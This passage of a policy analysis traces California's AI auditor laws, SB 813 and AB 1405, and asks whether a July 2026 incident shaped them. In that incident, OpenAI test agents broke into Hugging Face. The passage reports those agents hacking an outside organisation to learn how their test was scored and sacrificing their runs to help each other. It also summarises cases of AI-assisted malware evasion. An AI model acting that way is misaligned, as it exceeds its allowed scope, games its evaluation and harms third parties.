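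An earlier review of the test design could also have helped. OpenAI said that its network controls balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time, and that the restrictions varied by workload. An outside specialist might have asked whether a hacking test with safeguards switched off needed a live connection to a shared package service. The specialist could not have been expected to know about the undiscovered software flaws, but the first message board depended only on a login that many agents shared.

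OpenAI didn't need SB 813 to get this kind of help, since it brought in CrowdStrike and METR after the attack without any state scheme. In June and early July it had not decided to ask anyone, and a list of approved assessors would not have changed that.

### Objections to the design

The Business Software Alliance argued that SB 813's state system for approving assessors was premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to have AI audits, and its legislature had not decided which uses of AI needed one. The association also wrote that the system could favour particular methods before the field had matured. It wanted California to build on international standards instead, and pointed to a committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that had already published more than 20 standards related to AI. OpenAI was a member of the association, although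 it endorsed both bills.

The signed text partly addresses concerns about a California-only system. The agency must consider national and international standards, align its criteria with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable", and try to let companies reuse similar audits done for other purposes. California had no equivalent federal system to follow, and Newsom used the signing to call for one. OpenAI said it would prefer federal requirements but thought California could help establish the rules for a national system.

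The association is right that these duties are weak, because the agency could consider an international standard and then depart from it. But a departure would do little harm as long as no developer has to use the scheme, and the agency has until 2028 to learn from work elsewhere. The association's stronger objection is that SB 813 did not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work or independently validated methods. The agency could add such tests, but if it does not, a weak IVO could gain credibility from the state's approval.

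Both California laws and the Illinois law allow auditors to be paid by the companies they audit. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid upsetting its client, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result.

Defenders can reply that somebody has to pay auditors, and that an unpaid auditor isn't necessarily independent. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI for access and computing power. The California laws also prohibit the most blatant conflicts of interest and let the agency act against auditors who break the rules.

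This reply is fair, but auditors would still want to be rehired. Neither California law requires a company to change auditors after a set number of years or lets the state choose the auditor. Publishing the results would help, because others could later discover that an auditor had been too lenient. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, quoted a proposal from Anthropic under which outside evaluators would publish their reviews, including any disagreement with the company's main claims about risk. Illinois requires companies to publish at least a redacted report, but California doesn't require them to publish any findings, and it lets a developer that dislikes its auditor's conclusions stop having audits.

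The most serious objection is that the companies most in need of an audit can decline one. According to the committee's analysis, several bills had proposed requiring independent AI audits in California, but none of those requirements had become law. SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require audits either.

California could have required audits and given auditors time to prepare, as Illinois did. Illinois passed its requirement without waiting for a register of auditors, and allowed about 18 months between the signing and the first audits. The usual argument for California's approach is that a state needs competent auditors before it can require audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". The Illinois law partly supports this argument. Its large developers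 will need auditors with demonstrated competence from January 2028, the same month in which California's rules for IVOs are due, and a California designation could help an auditor prove its competence.

The Business Software Alliance feared the opposite, that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice. If courts treat an audit as relevant, companies may feel they need one to defend themselves. It asked for a clause barring anyone from using the absence of an audit, by itself, to prove negligence. The signed law has a similar protection for companies that do not follow an identified standard, but none that mentions the absence of an audit.

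The risk of lawsuits could therefore push companies toward audits, though it is hard to predict how strongly. It may also discourage some audits, since a report that lists unfixed problems could help the other side in court. Customers might press for audits of the products they buy, but they have much less reason to ask about a research model that never leaves the company. So for tests like those of July 2026, the main outside pressure would be the risk of a lawsuit from a victim such as Hugging Face.

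## What the bills' history shows

Both auditor bills were more than 16 months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Filing dates alone don't establish where the laws came from, but the legislature also publishes successive drafts, votes, staff analyses and the names of supporters and opponents, so most of the laws' contents can be dated.

### SB 813 before July 2026

By 26 March 2025, SB 813 already provided for private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to assess and certify AI models and applications. The attorney general would choose them for three-year terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis named the bill's sponsor as Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers.

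That draft did protect developers from lawsuits. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

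On 29 April 2025 McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. Certification would now create a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10 to 0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 23 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

McNerney revived the bill on 5 January 2026 with a new draft that dropped the presumption. It renamed the certifiers IVOs and assigned a new state commission to choose them. The Senate passed this version on 27 January. The special protection for certified developers was gone six months before the incident. The milder clause in the signed law, which makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not decisive, dates from amendments that McNerney accepted at a hearing on 1 July.

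In some ways the 2025 draft fit the events of July more closely than the signed law does. The draft would have required prospective certifiers to explain how they would deal with cybersecurity threats and with "artificial intelligence model autonomy and exfiltration", meaning models that act on their own or get copied out of secure systems. They would also have had to explain how developers would report incidents to them. The law Newsom signed contains neither requirement.

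### Earlier sources of the idea

McNerney credits the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Its authors included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The governor's office announced the final version on 17 June 2025 in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, describing it as a framework for "workable guardrails" based on evidence about what the most capable models can do.

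The final report can't be the origin of SB 813, because the bill already included private certifiers in March 2025. The experts published a draft that month, so the draft may have had some early influence. The final report more plausibly influenced the January 2026 rewrite.

The idea of approving auditors predates the bills. In March 2024, the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that government help write basic guidelines for AI audits, and it expected this work to include certifying auditors. Staff analyses of AB 1405 quote that recommendation at length. Anthropic called for outside testing of AI models in the same month, more than two years before the break-in.

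AB 1405 also had its main features well before July 2026. The draft of 3 April 2025, available on LegiPlex, required AI auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency, pay a fee and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and it allowed the public to report misconduct. Both schemes existed in draft by spring 2025, so the laws did not originate with the incident.

### AB 1405's year in committee

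The Assembly passed AB 1405 by 62 votes to 4 on 2 June 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in July. The Senate Appropriations Committee then put it on the suspense file, a list of expensive bills awaiting a decision on whether they are worth the money, and held it there on 29 August. The Government Operations Agency had estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year.

The same committee released the bill on 13 August 2026, by 5 votes to 2. Of the events in the legislative record, this vote is the most likely to have been affected by the incident. It came 23 days after OpenAI admitted its role and three days after Bauer-Kahan had questioned state officials about the break-in. The committee passed the text it had stopped a year earlier, without amendment and with the same cost estimate, so neither the wording nor the estimated cost explains the change.

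But the lawmakers behind the bills had planned the bill's return before the incident. They announced their partnership on 17 June (MLex, 2026), a day after McNerney amended SB 813 so that it would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. Until legislators removed that condition, which they had done by 24 August, leaving AB 1405 in committee would have kept both bills from taking effect.

SB 813 was itself on the Assembly appropriations committee's suspense file by August, and that committee released it the same day. The Senate committee had also changed. Anna Caballero, who chaired it when it considered AB 1405 in 2025, was not among the seven senators who voted in August 2026.

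Appropriations committees often decide suspense bills without giving reasons, so the record doesn't rule out that the incident changed the outcome. The June agreement is still the better explanation because it came before the incident and explains why both bills moved together.

### What legislators changed after the disclosure

The last drafts before OpenAI's disclosure are dated 2 July 2026 for SB 813 and 9 July 2025 for AB 1405. Legislators made their main changes to both bills between 24 and 26 August 2026. The table compares those drafts from before the disclosure with the signed laws.

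| Provision | Last draft before the disclosure | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813: who runs the scheme | A new state commission, due by 1 July 2027 | The Government Operations Agency, with rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| SB 813: standards | The commission writes minimum standards and advanced ones | The agency considers existing standards |
| SB 813: what an IVO must be good at | Judging whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum | Assessing the risks a system poses |
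| SB 813: grounds for removal | Five, including conflicts of interest and false statements | Much the same five, plus lapses in cybersecurity |
| SB 813: audits in lawsuits | Relevant but not decisive | Relevant but not decisive |
| AB 1405: start of compulsory registration | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| AB 1405: audits covered | Audits that a state statute requires | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law |
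| AB 1405: auditor taking a job with the client | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only during the audit |
| AB 1405: gaps in the auditor's access | No duty to mention them | The audit report must describe them |

Ordinary concerns about cost and administration explain the largest change, the loss of the commission. An analysis for the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 5 August estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. The commission would have been part of an agency that had opened only on 1 July. The state's Department of Technology, which has duties under SB 53, warned that two state bodies could make conflicting recommendations about the same frontier models.

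AB 1405's special treatment of accountants was probably also a response to the California Board of Accountancy, which had objected that the bill could create overlapping regulators for the same people.

The incident probably did not inspire three provisions that seem to respond to it. AB 1405 requires an audit report to describe whether a company has followed its own safety protocols, an issue close to what went wrong at OpenAI in June. But the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 1 July shows almost the same wording in SB 813, among the criteria for the advanced standards. When legislators dropped those standards in August, the wording appeared in AB 1405. The focus on internal controls also dates from the July hearing or earlier.

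The duty to describe gaps in access would have fit the situation of the METR team, which depended on OpenAI for its transcripts. Legislators added the duty on 25 August, the day before the team published its report. Auditors in other fields routinely state the limits of their work, so the idea need not have come from the Hugging Face incident.

The remaining clause, on cybersecurity, lets the agency consider removing an IVO for security lapses. It is not in the July draft, and the summer's AI break-ins may well have prompted it. It is the most likely sign of the summer's influence in either law, but a small one, because it concerns the auditor's security and would not make an AI developer isolate a test.

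Legislators also weakened the scheme by removing the commission, delaying the register and relaxing the rule on financial independence. The 24 August draft of SB 813 defined an IVO as having no financial dependence on the company it assessed. The 26 August draft replaced this with the rule in the signed law, which allows market-rate fees.

Other changes strengthened AB 1405 by banning auditors from reviewing their own work, giving the agency power to investigate them and widening the definition of a covered audit. The 2025 text applied only to audits required by statute, and California had not required any for private AI developers. These changes make the register more useful but don't address the incident in particular. Neither law gained a rule on test environments, on reporting a loss of control or on warning a company whose systems an agent has entered. There is therefore very little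 evidence that the incident shaped the laws' content.

### The reasons that staff and authors gave

None of the August 2026 staff analyses of the two bills mentions the incident. The omission is most telling in the 5 August analysis, which came two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and was current enough to cite the new Illinois audit law and a draft bill in Congress that would license IVOs nationally.

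The incident's absence from other passages means less, because staff reuse old text. The Senate floor analysis of AB 1405 from 17 August 2026 describes the federal report of March 2024 as having come out "last year", so that passage must date from 2025. SB 813's final Senate analysis still estimated the attorney general's cost of choosing certifiers, a task removed from the bill in January. Passages like these were written too early to mention the incident. Legislators may also have raised it in floor speeches, which such analyses do not record.

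The July analysis by Bauer-Kahan's committee, written before the agents had reached the internet, gives a fuller reason for the bills. Earlier bills to require audits of frontier models, health-care software and companion chatbots had failed. Technology trade groups objected that nobody had settled who was qualified to do such audits, what standards auditors should follow or who would hold them to account. The committee's staff concluded that the lack of this framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits. On that view, SB 813 and AB 1405 were meant to remove an objection that had helped to defeat the earlier bills.

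The analysis also called the lack of an audit requirement "more significant" because industry, federal policymakers and other states increasingly supported one. Staff repeated that sentence word for word in their analysis of the 24 August draft, without adding the previous month's events as a reason.

McNerney gave a different reason when SB 813 passed. In a statement quoted in MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026), the senator argued that California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. A politician's statement isn't a full account of a legislature's motives, but if McNerney, the bill's author, thought the bill passed because of the break-in, the statement was an obvious chance to say so.

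### The votes

Both bills had received more floor votes than they needed. SB 813 received 31 votes in the Senate in January, where it needed 21, and AB 1405 received 62 in the Assembly in 2025, where it needed 41. Both bills were at greater risk in the appropriations committees, each of which had temporarily stopped one of them or still could.

On 30 August 2026, the Assembly approved SB 813 by 67 votes to 6. Five Assembly members had voted against it in committee that summer. On the floor, three of them opposed it again and the other two did not vote.

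In the Senate, seven members voted against SB 813 in January and none did in August. LegiScan's roll call shows 39 in favour and one absent, while the action history gives 37 to 0. On either count, several of the seven must have switched unless they had left office. Taken alone, this is consistent with the incident having changed minds.

The Senate's vote on AB 1405 that day counts against this explanation. The bill passed 29 to 10, while no senator opposed SB 813, even though senators had the same recent news in mind for both. The difference between the bills is a more natural explanation. SB 813 had lost its expensive commission and now stated that no developer had to hire an IVO. AB 1405 still banned unregistered auditors from selling covered audits and was expected to cost millions of dollars a year.

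Assembly support for AB 1405 fell slightly over the same period, from 62–4 in June 2025 to 60–6. A two-vote change means little, but support certainly did not surge.

### Who changed position

The biggest shift among the groups lobbying on SB 813 happened before July. The opponents listed in the January 2026 Senate floor analysis included the Consumer Attorneys of California, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity Action. Several had attacked the original protection from lawsuits. By 1 July they were no longer listed as opponents, and the list of supporters had grown to include Oakland Privacy, the Omidyar Network and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body.

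Industry opposition to SB 813 changed after the disclosure. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill on 1 July, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless McNerney amended it. Neither is on the list of opponents from 30 August, but both were still opposing AB 1405 in late August. If alarm about the incident had changed their position, they would probably have softened on both bills. A more likely explanation is that removing the commission dealt with much of what they disliked in SB 813, since the Chamber had complained that seven people could not set standards for every industry that uses AI.

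The Business Software Alliance opposed AB 1405 in 2025 because it considered AI auditing immature, and it still opposed both bills at the end. It is missing from SB 813's list in July and is the only opponent on the list from 30 August, but it wrote then that it "continue[d] to oppose" the bill.

Encode did change its position. In July it offered to support SB 813 if the legislature, as well as the governor, could appoint members of the commission, and McNerney agreed. By the end of August the commission was no longer in the bill, but Encode still supported it.

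Anthropic was late to support the bills. The 27 August analysis of AB 1405 lists it as a supporter, but the one from the morning of 26 August does not, and it was backing SB 813 by 30 August. It wrote that IVOs would "check the homework" of AI developers. The incident may have affected the timing of Anthropic's support, but not its basic view. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models for several dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

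OpenAI is on neither bill's list of supporters, and it endorsed them on 9 September, too late to help them through the legislature. The company opposed separate state rules in 2025, but by the end of May 2026 it was publicly supporting the Illinois audit bill. It therefore changed its mind on state audits before its agents attacked anyone, though its request to strengthen SB 53 came afterwards.

### Does the record fit a focusing event?

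The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the idea of a focusing event in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon argued that public problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. People with a favourite proposal keep it ready and wait for a "policy window", a short period when they can attach it to a problem that politicians want to solve. A focusing event, such as a disaster, can open the window. Kingdon thought such events were rarely enough by themselves and usually worked by strengthening an existing concern.

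Thomas Birkland defined focusing events more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected Congress's agenda. A focusing event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or community. The public and policymakers must learn of it at about the same time.

The July incident fits this definition well. It did limited direct harm but showed that worse was possible, and California officials learned about it from the same company announcements as everyone else. Legislators' questions at the 10 August hearing show that it also got their attention.

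It is harder to show that the attention helped these bills. SB 813 does not appear to have needed a disaster to advance, since it had passed the Senate and cleared its Assembly policy committee a week before the agents got online. Illinois and Anthropic were already pushing in the same direction, and the draft bill in Congress had a similar aim, so any policy window for AI auditing in 2026 was already open by June.

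AB 1405 fits Kingdon's account better because it had been sitting idle, but the legislators behind it had started reviving it in June, before the July incident.

An event that strengthens an existing concern may not change a bill's text or appear in a staff analysis. The modest version of the claim is therefore hard to refute from legislative records, but the records also give little reason to believe it. Legislators frightened by the break-in might have toughened the bills, but they might equally have accepted weaker ones to pass something before the session ended.

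SB 813 would probably have passed without the incident, given its margin in January and the compromises of late August. It is less certain that AB 1405 would have passed. The Senate Appropriations Committee had already stopped it once, and the incident could have changed the outcome on 13 August. Only the committee's members or the people who lobbied them could provide evidence of that.

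## The week of 7 September 2026, day by day

The legislature had passed both auditor bills before the week began, so only Newsom's decision remained. He made it that week, when the news also covered a researcher's resignation, a report on spies and criminals using AI, a call for an industry slowdown and several bills in Congress. Few of the documents behind these events mention the break-in at Hugging Face, although commentators often treat the events as one reaction to rogue AI agents.

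| Date | Event | Does its own text mention the July incident? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September, evening | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Not in the posts that the press quoted |
| 9 September | OpenAI endorses four California bills | Not by name, though one of its proposals fits the incident closely |
| 9 September | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not in McNerney's release or the part of Newsom's statement that MLex quoted |
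| 10 September | Newsom signs child-safety bills | They deal with another subject |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes a report on misuse of its models | Not in the overview or the leading cases |
| 10 September | News breaks of a Senate safety bill under negotiation | The bill had no public text |
| September, exact day unclear | Sanders and Casar introduce a ban on superintelligence | Unclear from press accounts |
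| About 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley writes to OpenAI | Yes |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower development | Yes, as one of two reasons |

On 4 September, the Friday before, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that Wiener and the lawmakers from New York and Illinois had called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot". Their appeal for a slower, independently verified pace of development mentioned Hugging Face, but it was addressed to the companies, not the governor.

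### Tuesday 8 September: Coxon resigns

SB 813 reached Newsom at 4 p.m. on Tuesday. That evening, Pacific time, Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He had done this work for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic a few months earlier. The next day he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

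The announcement ran to seven posts, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quoted or summarised several of them. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people and builds better versions of itself. Coxon wrote that such systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He also wrote that the people building them sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they admitted their fear more freely in private than to the press.

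Coxon said they carried on because of competition. In his view, Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that it therefore had to get there first. He thought private companies should not be making this decision, and that fixing the problem might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

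This accusation is narrower than some headlines implied. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake.

None of the quoted posts names Hugging Face or the July incident. The warning about systems that can "hack anything" comes closest, and it would have reminded many readers in September of the summer's break-ins. But reporters made the connection explicit. The Associated Press story that PBS carried gave the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic as background. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal*, who had interviewed Coxon, was asked why this warning had gained wide attention when so many others had not. Ramkumar mentioned the hacking incidents,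 the severity of Coxon's claims and the fact that Coxon was quitting the industry.

PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views of the announcement by the evening of 9 September. Axios reported more than 115 million the same day, and the Associated Press said the posts had reached over 100 million people overnight. The sources probably took their counts at different hours, and the number of views can differ from the number of people. By 13 September, paddo counted 169 million views. Similar warnings in earlier resignations had reached far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

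Part of the difference was that colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on the science of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Within hours, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The figure is a personal estimate of something nobody can measure, but it was still remarkable for someone in that job to publish it.

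Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. paddo also counted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among Coxon's backers, quoting a call for "extreme caution". This is doubtful, because OpenAI's statement of 9 September attributed the phrase to something Pachocki had "recently" written about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, which may not have been a reply to Coxon.

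Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded immediately to the Associated Press. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. By paddo's count, OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

Sceptics noticed that the *Journal* had published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that several AI policy accounts shared the thread almost at once. That suggests a planned release, which is normal when someone wants a resignation to be noticed. Others objected that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly, with estimates ranging from six weeks to four months. His short time there makes him a weaker witness to what happens inside the company, but it doesn't weaken the support from people who still worked there.

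### Wednesday 9 September: OpenAI's endorsement and the signing

Lehane's statement for OpenAI came out the next day. In it, Lehane set out the company's position on federal rules, state laws, industry standards and international cooperation, and presented its endorsement of the four California bills as a way to keep up momentum until Congress acts. OpenAI said it had not supported some of these bills in the past, without specifying which bills, and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

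OpenAI's stated reason was how capable its models had become. The statement doesn't mention Hugging Face, the July incident or Coxon. But it lists stronger isolation for OpenAI's research systems, wider monitoring of models under test, and clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern. All three correspond to things that went wrong before the break-in.

The closest match is a proposal to legally require companies to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their model gets past during development or testing, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or data there. OpenAI wrote that it had already argued for this in California. The rule would have covered Hugging Face, whose staff spent several days not knowing whose agents had attacked them, but it would not have helped them much because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering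 it.

OpenAI had not linked its move towards regulation to the attack on Hugging Face, but some commentators did. Nair (2026) wrote that the attack had "clearly accelerated" the move. That may be true despite OpenAI's omission, because a company has obvious reasons not to mention its worst failure in a policy statement. But Nair's only evidence was the order of events, and Nair also wrongly described SB 813 as mandating risk assessments.

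Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day. In a local news report, Ramos placed the signing on Wednesday, and McNerney's release gives the date as "today". Some accounts suggest Thursday, probably because MLex carried Newsom's official statement in an item dated 10 September. MLex's excerpt refers to the "scale and potential consequences of this technology" and does not mention any particular event.

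The order of the endorsement and the signing is less certain. Lehane described the four bills as passed by the legislature and "headed to Governor Newsom", so OpenAI evidently wrote the statement before the signing, perhaps only hours before. An endorsement that late could have reassured the governor, but it left very little time to change his mind.

The release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office doesn't name the July incident, but it says that "just this week we learned" that powerful AI systems working with AI agents pose real threats to humanity. The timing fits Coxon's announcement, made the evening before. The mention of agents fits the July attack better, because that attack was unusual for its use of teams of agents, while Coxon's quoted posts are about superintelligence and a race between companies. But OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack seven weeks earlier, and its full report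 was already two weeks old.

### Thursday 10 September: child safety and a threat report

Newsom signed child-safety bills on Thursday. They were part of the same wave of technology legislation as the auditor laws, but they concerned what chatbots do to children and had no connection with agents breaking out of a test. SB 1119, which OpenAI had endorsed the day before, is a measure of this kind. As Lehane described it, the bill would require age checks, parental controls, risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots used by children and teenagers. California legislators had several reasons to be interested in AI, and even in AI audits, that year.

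Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report that commentators count among the week's events, also came out on Thursday. The latest in a series, it presents case studies of people using the company's Claude models for crime, spying, propaganda and weapons work. Anthropic's investigators found and shut down these operations between December 2025 and August 2026. The company wrote that these were its most notable cases and not typical misuse, so they can't show how common such misuse is. Outsiders also have to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of what its customers did.

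The main finding on hacking is that hackers had moved from asking AI for advice to having it carry out much of the work. One Russian-speaking group, whose methods looked like those of a state espionage service, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It set up AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software. If the products had, the agents rewrote and retested the software until it went undetected. The same group broke into companies that run guest wifi for hotels to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers who stayed at those hotels.

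Criminals with fewer resources also carried out large attacks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for login credentials their developers had left inside. Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a good indication of who is behind it.

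The press paid more attention to the cases that didn't involve hacking. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) highlighted an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces, and a team in northern Yemen that used it to write missile guidance software. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for 25 million phones. When Claude refused the most sensitive requests from researchers trying to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily, the platform they were using sent those requests to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese AI companies of trying to copy Claude's abilities.

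Neither the report's overview nor its leading cases on hacking mention the July incident, and there is little reason they should. In Anthropic's cases, people chose the targets and a model helped them, while in July the agents chose a target that no person had given them. A company can ban a criminal's account, but that remedy does not fit the July incident, in which the offending user was OpenAI itself. Basu still had good reason to cover the report as part of the week's safety debate, because both kinds of event involve AI carrying out attacks with little human effort.

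### The bills in Congress

Commentators who mention "a Senate bill" from that week could mean either of two proposals, and they were at different stages.

The bill more closely connected to the week's news was still under negotiation. Citing a Semafor report of 10 September, LaCasse wrote that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were working on a safety bill together. People who knew about the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive. They thought the bill was the only realistic chance of passing safety legislation before the November elections, and that the senators might introduce it as early as the following week. It is unclear whether they did. No provisions were public beyond Klobuchar's promise of "commonsense guardrails", so nobody could compare the bill with California's laws or check whether it mentioned the July incident.

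The other is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by early December, when Sanders again called for a pause and a ban.

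The pair introduced the bill in September, but accounts differ on when. Some commentators that week wrote as if the ban had already been introduced, while LaCasse wrote that Sanders was planning it. On 13 September, paddo wrote that Sanders was still drafting it and had been working on it since before Coxon resigned. The sponsors may have announced the bill before they filed it, though that is a guess. The press accounts focus on what the bill would ban and don't establish whether its text refers to the July incident.

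Casar's concern about escaping agents came first. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) demanded full answers by 15 September to questions he had first sent on 10 August, and complained that the company was withholding the logs that would let outsiders test its assurances. The questions were about the three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems, not about OpenAI's agents.

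Other federal measures, most of them older, did name the July incident or the summer's hacks in general. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July, Trahan called the attack on Hugging Face a "preview of the catastrophic risk this technology can pose", according to Hashim's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The act would require larger developers to have an independent compliance audit every year, which goes well beyond anything in SB 813 or AB 1405. The incident did not prompt the bill, though. Hashim described the introduction as the official debut of an existing bill, with a new name and some new provisions.

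According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's 8 September briefing, *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran was more directly a response to agents hacking other companies. It would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models and to report any use of that power to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Companies that ignored an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The briefing mentions a Senate bill by Mark Warner, S.5061, which would make security reviews by the National Security Agency compulsory. That bill also predates Coxon's announcement.

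The only clear reference to July's Hugging Face attack in that week's Senate business was in a letter from Hawley, a Missouri Republican, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hawley wrote that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate it, called the company's conduct "reckless" and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October. Sanders arranged a closed briefing for senators, to be held the following week, on AI's dangers. The expected speakers included Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the July attack.

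Politicians in Washington disagreed about what to do. Basu reported that House members from both parties wanted to cancel a recess until Congress had acted on AI, but on Friday 11 September President Trump dismissed fears of extinction and said losing the AI race to China was the greater danger.

### Saturday 12 September: Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026), the head of OpenAI's main rival, made the week's clearest reference to the July incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The essay is dated only September 2026, but paddo places its publication on the 12th.

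Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had become increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that progress had sped up sharply since about the start of summer. The second was what he called "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about a more capable group of agents with the same disposition. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

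That forecast is Amodei's own, and the July evidence supports only part of it. The outside investigators did find agents sacrificing their own runs to help others, as he wrote. But he also described the agents' targets as unrelated to their task, which isn't quite right, because they attacked Hugging Face thinking it might hold information about how their test was scored. More capable agents would need a reason to attack more widely, but a network of hijacked computers would be useful for a great many goals.

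Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for others.

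The embedded evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. This would go much further than California's auditor laws. Unlike an annual auditor, an evaluator working inside OpenAI might have been there to object when staff let the June test continue.

On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo argued that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested a possible temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. They still disagreed in late November, when Amodei published a sequel. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quoted him as still regarding a pause as "infeasible and undesirable".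 Lifland wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

### What the order of events can prove

Coxon resigned after both auditor bills had passed the legislature, so the resignation can't have helped them pass. Amodei's essay and Anthropic's threat report came after the signing, so neither can have contributed to the laws.

Nothing suggests that Newsom's office had advance notice of the resignation, the report or the essay, although officials sometimes hear about things before the public does. The *Journal* had spoken to Coxon before he posted, and Anthropic wrote that it had shared intelligence from its cases with the authorities where appropriate.

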